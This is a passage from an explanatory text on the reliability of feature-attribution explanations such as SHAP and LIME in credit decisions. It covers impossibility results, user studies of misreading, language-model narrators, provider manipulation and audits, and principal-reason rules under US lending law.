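| Median customer | LIME, weight halves per replaced figure | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Median customer | LIME, very narrow kernel | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Approved applicant | Kernel SHAP | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Approved applicant | LIME, weight halves per replaced figure | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Approved applicant | LIME, very narrow kernel | 0.58 | 0.52 |

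Both features push towards refusal in every row, and each scores at least 0.25. Their ranking depends on the comparison, because debt scores higher against the median customer and income scores higher against the approved applicant. If the applicant had asked specifically how they differed from approved applicants, only the last three rows would apply. Income scores higher in all three, so the explanation could then also report that "income counted more".

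Choosing which settings to test takes some judgement. If the list includes absurd settings, almost nothing will hold across all of them, but a lender could make almost any result hold by listing only settings that favour it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that researchers can restrict the candidate explanations but recommends that they report the restriction as an assumption. It also recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations instead of picking one arbitrarily.

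The analyst can keep the number of queries manageable by reusing them. Three groupings, four replacements, five widths and two forms of surrogate make 120 combinations. The width and form affect only the fit, so the analyst can use the same altered inputs for all ten combinations of width and form. With 5,000 queries per sample, one pass then takes 60,000 queries instead of 600,000.

When two methods still disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that both explain the same output in the same units, then comparing their baselines and treatment of missing features, and then measuring each method's approximation error with a larger budget. Only a difference that remains after all this counts as a substantive disagreement. They also offer a ten-item reporting checklist, as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. For the chart in the refusal letter, it might read:

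| Item | Entry for the loan chart |
|---|---|
| Model and output | the bank's model; probability of default for one applicant |
| Features and display | income and debt; signed bars |
| Baseline | median customer |
| Meaning of a missing feature | the median figure replaces the applicant's |
| Sampling design | all four combinations; weight halves per replaced figure |
| Axioms | scores and intercept give 0.767, not 0.80, so local accuracy fails |
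| Approximation and randomness | four queries, no random sampling |
| Sanity check | result of the same procedure on a randomised model |
| Fidelity and stability | skill of 0.93; identical scores in repeated runs |
| Known failure modes | the bars divide a joint effect of 0.30 between them |

Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for a credit-risk model with 14 columns, explained with an exact version of SHAP for trees. They report using 1,000 reference records and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated. Their entry for fidelity and stability gives only a fidelity figure, though the checklist requires both.

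None of the ten items on the checklist requires a second run with different settings. The bank could complete the checklist for its chart, naming the median customer as the baseline, without discovering that income outranks debt when the baseline is approved applicants. The table of reruns should therefore accompany the checklist.

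## What readers conclude from attribution scores

Suppose the bank follows all of this advice by naming its baseline, publishing the reruns and printing exact Shapley values of 0.25 for income and 0.35 for debt. The applicant still has to interpret these scores, which divide the 0.60 gap between the median customer's estimate and the applicant's. The applicant may conclude that debt accounts for more of this gap than income does, and that on average each feature raised the estimate.

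Many applicants will want to know whether a higher income would help. They can't learn this from the sign of an attribution score, even when the target model is a plain sum. In the earlier credit score, income minus twice the debt, the refused applicant's contributions were −10 for income and −4 for debt compared with the average applicant. Both are negative, yet a higher income would raise the credit score and a higher debt would lower it.

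With this model, a reader who knows the baseline can still recover each feature's weight by dividing its contribution by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. That gives −10/(40 − 50) = 1 for income and −4/(10 − 8) = −2 for debt. No such calculation works for more flexible models.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP scores alone are not guaranteed to show how a flexible model responds when a feature changes. For example, suppose half of a bank's customers have an income of 30, half have an income of 80, and an applicant has an income of 50. The three models below estimate default risk from income alone and follow straight lines between the values shown.

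| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| **SHAP score of income** | **0.20** | **0.20** | **−0.20** |

Models A and B give income the same score, but a small rise in income lowers the applicant's risk in A and raises it in B. Models A and C make the same prediction at every income between 45 and 55, yet their income scores have opposite signs. The score compares the applicant with customers whose incomes are 30 and 80, so it depends on the model's predictions at those incomes.

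The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the baseline, a property also called local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever the target model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

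Some of the baseline must also lie outside the range of changes the reader is asking about, as the incomes of 30 and 80 do here. The target model must come from a class flexible enough to bend outside that range, which neural networks of reasonable size can do.

For any behaviour near the applicant, such as "risk falls as income rises", we can build a model that depends only on income and behaves that way. Linearity and completeness together make income's score equal to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over the baseline. We can then give income any score, such as 0.20, by raising or lowering the model's output for baseline customers outside the applicant's neighbourhood, which leaves the behaviour near the applicant unchanged. The same construction works for "risk rises as income rises", so a score of 0.20 is compatible with both.

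To state the result formally, suppose a reader has some rule for deciding from the scores whether the estimate falls or rises with income. Call the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that fall its specificity, and its lowest probability among all models that rise its sensitivity. Then

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1 .$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

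This result describes the worst case. A rule could fail for some contrived model and still work for most models that banks train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered models of the form $ax^n-x$, explained at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that, under a condition on the baseline, the score and the slope differ in sign for between a quarter and a half of these models. With $n=2$ and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the share is 30%. However, the version in the main text omits a condition on the baseline's mean. If every baseline value is 0.9, the stated condition holds, but the signs differ for fewer than 1% of the models.

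Their experiments on trained networks are stronger evidence. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and computed attribution scores for 20 inputs per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They used the scores to predict whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were little better than guessing in almost every test.

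Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. The experiment ran LIME without bins and drew samples close to the explained row, with a spread of about a third of a standard deviation. LIME's default settings are far less local, so the result doesn't apply to them.

The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the target model is linear, the reader can recover its slopes from the scores and the baseline, as above. For a small enough change, the gradient is reliable. For larger changes, the reader can query the target model directly. With model A or B, a single query at an income of 55 shows whether that rise would help.

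An applicant who asks about income alone needs only a handful of direct queries, but it takes many more when many features may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features that can each move by 5%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. Detecting a 1% change in the output with probability above 90% then takes about 20,000 random queries.

### A zero score in a medical study

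Researchers also draw conclusions from attribution scores that the scores don't support. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 article in *Nature* by Liu and colleagues, who used Shapley values to study how the eligibility criteria of cancer trials affect the hazard ratio for overall survival, which compares the death rates of two groups of patients. Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on this ratio.

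The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it concerns features with many possible values, whereas a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But the inference can still fail, for the same reason that "good" scored zero in the sentiment example. If a criterion lowers the hazard ratio by 0.1 on its own and raises it by 0.1 alongside a second criterion, its Shapley value is zero, but dropping it would change the hazard ratio in both cases. To find out whether a criterion matters in a particular trial, the researchers would have to recompute the result without it. They can't tell from the Shapley values whether their conclusion was wrong for any real criterion.

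### Data scientists and flawed data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists know these limits, using two tools. One was SHAP, applied to an ensemble of decision trees. The other displayed the curves of an additive model, so its charts show the model itself, without a surrogate.

The researchers asked six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into the Adult income data. They gave 11 other data scientists this data, a trained model, one of the tools and a short tutorial, along with questions that pointed towards each problem.

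| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Average age of 38 filled in for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Model trained on data from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

These counts are generous because participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Duplicate columns and arbitrary bins, two of the problems they missed most often, can reorder a chart of scores without any change in what the model has learned. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw that the age of 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, couldn't say why, and decided it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly.

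Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. They asked respondents to describe the axis that shows the scores. For explanations of a single prediction, only 5.6% described it accurately and 54.6% didn't understand the chart at all. Many in the second group mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true outcomes.

About half of the respondents saw charts with scrambled feature names, so the least important features appeared most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests they paid some attention to the content. But they were no less confident in the explanations or willing to deploy the model. Across all versions, about two thirds of respondents gave the model a deployment rating above neutral.

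Respondents with the additive model read their charts more accurately than those with SHAP, felt more confident and reported less mental effort. This gives limited support for using readable models from the start, because the two groups saw differently designed charts of different models and the advantage might come from the layout.

In both groups, respondents who had worked with machine learning for longer made fewer reading errors and were less willing to deploy the model.

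### Confidence in things the chart does not show

In that survey, confidence was a fairly good sign of accuracy (correlation 0.49). The accuracy questions covered only what the charts displayed, such as which feature ranked third. Confidence is a much worse guide when people infer something that a chart doesn't display.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* reports an experiment in which 200 people saw four kinds of explanation: a feature-importance chart, a picture of the model's decision boundary, a counterfactual (a small change to the input that would alter the prediction) and the structure of the model itself. For each, they judged one statement that the explanation supported and one that it left open. The target models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so a poor surrogate can't account for the participants' mistakes.

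Participants understood the feature-importance chart and the decision boundary best, but they also read too much into them most often. On statements that an explanation supported, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't, but on statements it left open, people who invented an answer were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't know. Making a chart easier to read may therefore lead people to draw more wrong conclusions from it, and a developer who asks users only whether the chart is clear won't notice.

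### One prediction, three explanations

In *Explanation Navigator*, three of the same researchers (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) later studied how such inferences arise. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The participants looked at an applicant called Alex, whose request for a higher credit limit had received a score of 31 from a neural network.

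Each participant saw three explanations of this score in this order: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the prediction would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. For each explanation, participants answered the same four questions, though no single explanation answers all four: which features had the biggest impact, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50.

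When an explanation contained the answer, participants generally found it. When it didn't, they rarely noticed.

| Explanation | What participants assumed | Number of nine |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A score shows what happens if the feature changes | 4 |
| SHAP | The signs show how to change features to improve the outcome | 3 |
| Counterfactual | The features to change are the most important ones | 7 |
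| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows whether the current value helped | 4 |
| ICE curves | The shape or steepness of a curve shows importance | 9 |
| ICE curves | The position on the curve shows the current contribution | 6 |
| ICE curves | Other applicants have similar curves | 9 |

The impossibility theorem rules out the first assumption. One participant reasoned that three features with negative contributions must have low values, so Alex should increase them. In the credit score example at the start of this section, that advice would be right for income but would worsen the applicant's debt problem.

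Readers of feature attributions also make the last assumption, that one person's explanation applies to everyone. Chromik and colleagues found in 2021 that readers of local feature-importance charts drew conclusions about the model's general behaviour. They linked this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand something far better than they do. A short explanation of a single case can strengthen this illusion because it seems complete.

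Xuan and colleagues then showed participants all three explanations together on a dashboard. The dashboard contained the answer to every question, but participants didn't reliably correct themselves. They tended to settle on one explanation and use it for everything. One participant had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw a similar ranking in the SHAP chart and concluded that reading importance from a curve was a valid method. Another found the SHAP chart confusing and ignored it.

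A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. Participants could find the right information and still keep their wrong idea of what the first explanation meant.

These interviews show that the form of an explanation affects which mistakes people make. People may read a feature's contribution in a SHAP chart as advice to change that feature. They may also take the changes suggested by a counterfactual as a measure of how important each feature is. Nine people are too few to estimate how common each mistake is.

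Larger experiments have compared forms of explanation, but with less detail about what readers inferred. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), 127 volunteers predicted the decisions of a simple AI system. Counterfactual explanations made their predictions more accurate than descriptions with no explanation did, but no more accurate than causal explanations did. Even so, participants were more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. They also understood explanations about categories better than explanations about continuous quantities, which matters for lending because income and debt are continuous.

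*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared four forms of explanation in a loan task. Participants who saw counterfactuals understood the explanation less well than those who saw feature scores. In their comments, 12 participants called rules useful and easy to understand, 11 favoured examples of similar applications, 8 favoured feature scores and 6 favoured counterfactuals.

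The two experiments had different results on how much people like counterfactuals, and neither shows which form of explanation leads to the fewest false beliefs about the target model. They give little support for choosing between a linear surrogate and a tree for the reader's sake. A developer would do better to start from the question readers need answered.

### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

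The same scores can also appear in different charts. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) discusses bar charts and the more elaborate waterfall and force plots. A waterfall plot starts at the baseline output and adds the scores one after another until it reaches the prediction. A force plot places the scores end to end on a single line, with those that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other.

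For the loan applicant, a bar chart shows the scores 0.25 and 0.35 but may leave out the starting value of 0.20. A waterfall plot includes the starting value and makes clear that the scores explain a difference. But it also shows intermediate totals, and only the first and last values in the plot are outputs of the bank's model. If income comes first, the plot climbs from 0.20 to 0.45 and then to 0.80. A reader could easily take 0.45 for the estimate for a customer with the applicant's income and an ordinary debt, but the model returns 0.30 for that customer. If debt comes first, the intermediate total is 0.55, and the model returns 0.40 for the corresponding customer.

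One data scientist observed by Kaur and colleagues wondered whether reading the size of a contribution from a force plot required calipers, and complained that different charts used different scales. Many other participants didn't notice the different scales and misjudged how much individual features had contributed.

Highlighted text can also mislead readers through its display. For example, a word's length affects how influential it seems. A developer can compensate for such a bias by changing the display, but has to measure it first.

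### Language models as narrators

Developers increasingly ask a language model to describe attribution charts in words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested how readers respond. They showed 128 people seven visual explanations, including a LIME chart and two kinds of SHAP chart, once alone and once with a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model being explained works and one about trusting its prediction.

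With the text, the average rating rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. Understanding increased in all seven scenarios, and it increased most among people who rarely used explanation tools. An earlier round with 63 other participants and texts by GPT-4o gave similar results.

The study didn't test whether participants had understood the charts correctly, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a fluent text could create an illusion of understanding. They had also instructed the language model to add an analogy, a practical benefit and any available figures on improved accuracy to its description of the charts. In the scenario about faulty circuit boards, participants read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This scenario had the largest gain in rated understanding, at 0.53 points. Some of the extra trust may therefore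 have come from favourable information about the tool rather than from the explanation of the prediction.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) measured task performance, but it too used language models as readers. A model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, SHAP scores explained each forecast, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the scores into short texts. The same two language models then made 2,730 judgments across five experiments. The judges always saw the forecast and the input data. In the comparisons below, they also saw the SHAP scores, so the text was the only addition.

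| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict the effect of changing the top three features | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Accept a forecast made from normal data | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Reject a forecast made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the third task, the texts accompanied only the examples. None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. The experiments were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, particularly in the third task, where plausible effects ranged from slightly lower odds of a correct answer to odds more than four times as high.

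The last row is more worrying. Lukassen and colleagues had altered the past figures so that consumption looked unusually low in cold weeks and unusually high in warm ones. SHAP correctly described how the forecasting model used these figures, and the texts correctly described the SHAP scores. After reading the texts, the judges accepted 85% of the bad forecasts, up from 70%. They also accepted slightly more of the good ones, so the texts seem to have made them more accepting in general and no better at telling good forecasts from bad.

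The fifth experiment was a placebo test. The judges estimated the forecast's error with no text, with the correct text or with a text about a different week. With no text, they were right in 45.0% of cases and their confidence averaged 3.81 on a five-point scale. The figures were 47.9% and 3.95 with the correct text, and 45.8% and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding a text raises confidence whatever its content. The evidence is suggestive, because the increase with the wrong text narrowly missed statistical significance.

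People may react differently from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are now older models. A newer narrator might warn the reader that a winter week with summer consumption is odd. But a developer can't rely on that without testing it, and a narrator given only the chart can't detect that a feature's score would reverse with another baseline. Any artefact in the scores passes into the text, where it may be harder to spot than in a chart because a sentence such as "your debt was the main reason" sounds final.

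### Telling readers where an explanation stops

Adding more explanations or more text doesn't reliably correct readers' mistakes. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and then shows an explanation that can. For example, if someone looking at a SHAP chart asks which way to change a feature, the chatbot explains that the chart shows only the feature's current contribution. To avoid relying on the language model to infer each method's scope, meaning the questions it can answer, the chatbot uses a list that the developers wrote.

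The researchers tested this online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves. One group got only the explanation and a brief note on what it showed. A second group used a version of the chatbot that stated the scope but offered no further explanation, and a third used the full chatbot. Afterwards, all participants answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot's help. For six of the questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

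| Correct answers | Brief note | Scope stated | Scope stated, further explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who saw a SHAP chart with only a brief note gave unsupported answers to more than two thirds of the questions the chart couldn't answer. Stating the scope improved results by 21 percentage points, and also showing a suitable explanation added another 16. Participants also got better at the questions the chart did answer, so the improvement can't come simply from answering "cannot tell" more often.

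The paper reports overall accuracy for SHAP of 49.3% with the note and 76.0% with the full chatbot, but the separate results work out to 44.3% and 71.6%. The gain is about 27 percentage points either way.

Some of the gain over the brief note may come from extra practice. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants, and they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since both groups spent similar amounts of time. The test came immediately after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether people would still remember the limits of a SHAP chart a month later.

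By an automated count, 77.5% of the participants' questions to the chatbots asked about things that the explanation on the screen didn't cover. When the explanation was a SHAP chart, the most common of these questions were about what the applicant could do to change the result.

People who were told only what the SHAP chart couldn't show gave it lower ratings for sufficient detail than people who got the brief note. The ratings recovered when the chatbot also supplied the missing information. A company that judges its explanations by customer satisfaction would therefore have a reason to leave out their limits, unless it also answers the questions those limits raise.

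*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes that developers identify in advance the misunderstandings an explanation is likely to cause, then pair it with a second explanation that corrects them without repeating or contradicting the first. The dashboard interviews suggest that readers also need to know which question each explanation answers, or they may treat the second as confirmation of their mistake.

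For the refusal letter, the bank could put both elements next to the chart:

> The bars divide the difference between your estimate (0.80) and a typical customer's (0.20). They do not show what would happen if your income or debt changed. If you had a typical income and your current debt, your estimate would be 0.40, and we would lend to you.

The last sentence comes from a direct query to the bank's model, so it doesn't depend on a surrogate or on how a joint effect is divided. It answers the question that misled the applicant at the beginning. But readers can't ask a printed letter their own questions, and in the online study most of the unsupported conclusions remained when readers were given only a brief note. Before relying on such a letter, the bank should test it on some applicants, including a few questions whose right answer is "cannot tell".

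## Choosing between conflicting explanations in practice and in law

A bank that reruns its explainer with different settings may get several defensible explanations for one refusal, but the applicant usually receives only one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanations conflict and how people choose between them. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one explanation method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

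### Measuring disagreement

The data scientists mostly ignored differences in the size of scores, because LIME and SHAP report different quantities. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, four of which use only the top $k$ features.

Suppose two charts rank five features of a loan application. The first lists years in the job, debt, income, savings and age, in that order. The second swaps debt and income, and it shows years in the job as raising the risk where the first shows it as lowering the risk. With $k=3$, the measures give:

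| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top three features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Sign agreement | share that both contain with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | share that both contain in the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the full rankings | 0.9 |
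| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs of features in the same order | 0.9 |

The same two charts agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tabular, text and image data. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset, which has 20 features compared with 7 in COMPAS. In news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same segments and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

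Feature agreement on the COMPAS data was higher than rank agreement, but chance explains part of the difference. Any two lists of five features drawn from the same seven share at least three, and random lists share 71% of their features on average. Two random rankings put a given feature in the same position only one time in seven.

Some of these conflicts also provide little information about the model. A plain gradient and a Shapley value measure different things, so Sarpong and Commey think it would be strange if they agreed. *GRANITE* (2026) defines conflict more narrowly, requiring that both explanations measure the same kind of influence on the same behaviour. Any remaining disagreement must come from how they simulate missing features or treat joint effects. The method looks for regions of the data where these choices make no difference.

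Later studies have also found conflicts, though not everywhere. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) used SHAP and LIME to explain an ensemble trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. Of the 17 features, eight were in both methods' top ten, but the Kendall correlation between the rankings was only 0.43. For eight features, this means the two methods put 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order. They ran SHAP on 100 applications and LIME on 50, so the choice of cases may account for some of the difference.

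They also report that income's score was positive almost as often as it was negative, and treat this as a sign of instability. But SHAP compares each applicant with a reference population, and about half of any population earns more than its median, so a nearly even split can also occur when the explanations are stable.

Two studies varied the model instead of the explanation method. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used Taiwanese data on credit card defaults. The strongest and weakest variables kept their ranks from model to model, while those in the middle often changed rank. If a refusal letter lists four reasons, the first may therefore be reliable and the fourth fairly arbitrary. In Thackshanaramana B's comparison of models, there was substantial disagreement in over 60% of comparisons on a text dataset with 856 features, but in under 20% on a banknote dataset with four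 features.

In Katakam's tests on two real datasets, by contrast, five methods ranked the features about equally well. But Katakam averaged each method's scores over many people before ranking the features, and averaging can hide conflicts between the methods' explanations for any one person.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, to compare pairs of charts for the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input only 7.0% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave were about a method's general merits, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said that one chart matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

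Intuition is a particularly risky guide. Someone who doesn't expect a model to use race may reject the one chart that shows it does.

Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven settled them by personal rules of thumb, which included ease of use and good documentation. Five had no way of settling them, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, is therefore based on 12 of the 14 participants.

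Measuring fidelity doesn't always settle which explanation to choose, because fidelity tests can also conflict. One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the features named in the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, the earlier fraud filter raises an alert if either address has changed. If a customer has changed both, an explanation that names only the home address gets a perfect score for sufficiency, because that change alone triggers the alert. But it gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness, because the other address change still triggers the alert when the home address is removed.

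Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that each test checks a different claim about the model, so a practitioner has to decide which claim the explanation is meant to convey before choosing a test. This advice is more useful than searching for the best metric, but it leaves the decision to whoever writes the explanation.

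### When the provider prefers one answer

A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one the applicant can't contest. Bordt and colleagues call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial, and argue that explanations computed after the fact fail in adversarial situations.

Lawmakers hope explanations will build trust and help people contest a decision or do better next time, but an explanation can do these things only if it is correct. For a complicated model, there is no single true reason to check it against. The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings and often the reference data. The provider also chooses the model, and two equally accurate models can yield different reasons. The recipient sees one plausible chart and cannot show that it is wrong. In one of Bordt and colleagues' examples,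 the SHAP chart of an accurate cancer classifier was hard to distinguish from that of a classifier trained on random labels.

In their view, bringing in an outside examiner doesn't make the explanation useful. The examiner must be able to query the model to check that a chart is related to it, and an examiner who can query the model can test directly for discrimination without the chart.

This last step is convincing for an examiner who looks for patterns across thousands of applications, but less so for an applicant, who can't query the model and may only want to know whether the bank has recorded the right income. The provider's freedom is also limited, since in the loan case income and debt both pointed towards refusal under every combination of settings.

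*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes what a provider might gain from choosing freely between explanations. A company could avoid liability by blaming an accident on the driver instead of its vehicle. An employer could give useful advice to applicants it likes and useless advice to others. A lender could point customers towards changes that lead to the most profitable interest rate, and a recruiter could sell advertising for a course next to the explanation "your CV lacks Python". In each case the explanation is technically correct. The scenarios are hypothetical, so they don't show how common such manipulation is.

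The most studied danger is fairwashing, which means promoting a false impression that a model is fair. Goethals and colleagues review work showing that a provider can select explanations that omit a model's reliance on sensitive characteristics. A surrogate can also look fairer than the unfair model it closely matches, so high fidelity does not prove that an explanation represents the model's fairness accurately.

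### Fixed rules, disclosure and audits

One remedy is to take the choice of explanation method away from the provider. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation, and to give the people affected a say. This would stop a bank from picking a different method for each applicant. But they doubt that any method is best everywhere, and a compulsory method's artefacts would affect everyone's explanations. The bank could also still choose the model, and thereby the reasons applicants are given.

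Goethals and colleagues see disclosure of the method and settings as a short-term solution. Disclosure makes frequent changes harder to hide, but it doesn't reveal which methods and settings the provider tried and dropped. The reporting checklist described earlier doesn't reveal this either.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an auditor could detect selective explanations. A simulated provider withheld explanations that involved sex or family status while claiming to follow a neutral criterion. The explanations for the first ten cases were all consistent with that claim, but when the audit covered 100 cases, eight broke the stated rule. Standard quality measures could not expose the selection because ordinary variation between random seeds often affected them more than the selection did.

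The experiments concerned counterfactuals, but feature attributions allow a similar range of choices. Hinns and colleagues conclude that standard procedures and reproducible results offer better protection than trying to detect problems afterwards. A provider that had to register its settings and random seeds before receiving any applications could not choose them to suit a particular refusal.

Goethals and colleagues also recommend independent audits, but what an audit can detect depends on the auditor's access. Hinns and colleagues say that an auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting selection. An auditor who sees the code can check that the explanations follow the stated procedure, but can't prove that the provider considered no others. Direct tests of the model avoid this problem, but even a model that passes them will refuse some people, who still need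 reasons.

### Models that need no surrogate

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models that people can read directly, such as short rule lists or scoring systems, instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasons that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere unless it equals the original model, in which case nobody would need the original. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, repeat this argument as part of a broader attack on explaining opaque models after the fact.

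The argument works well against a global surrogate that people read in place of the model, but less well against a single attribution, which can be exact without reproducing the whole model. The Shapley values in the loan case are an example.

Critics of readable models usually object that they predict less accurately. Rudin replies that the difference is often small or absent on tables of meaningful features. Pratama and Tseng say that in credit scoring, complex models are so much more accurate than simple ones that lenders won't give them up. In their own results, however, an ensemble of five models caught only six more defaults out of 1,422 than a random forest at the chosen cut-off, although it beat the best single model on a standard measure of ranking quality. A random forest is itself hard to read, so this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a simple scorecard would lose.

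A readable model also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because somebody still has to decide which comparison to use when deriving a reason for refusal from a formula such as the earlier credit score.

### Principal reasons under American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the principal reasons or explain that the applicant may ask for them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason.

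Shanklin and colleagues report that the official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to describe accurately the factors it actually considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the interpretation prescribes no single method of choosing reasons. In its two examples, the lender names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who scored at or just above the pass mark or for all applicants. The lender can therefore use either baseline, even though a similar switch reversed the main reason in the credit score example.

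The interpretation dates from 1985, when a lender could usually look up an applicant's points for each factor and subtract. A model with joint effects has no separate points for each factor. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo propose using Shapley values instead. They group related columns into factors that a lender can name in a letter, compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and report the factors with the largest contributions.

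Their procedure allows several reference profiles, and their illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every column. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a profile close to the approval threshold fits the law better, because the letter should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. They are less sure that Shapley values should decide which reasons come first, and give this example:

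| Factor | Effect on the log-odds of default | Shapley value | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4, jointly with high utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 4, jointly with short history | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

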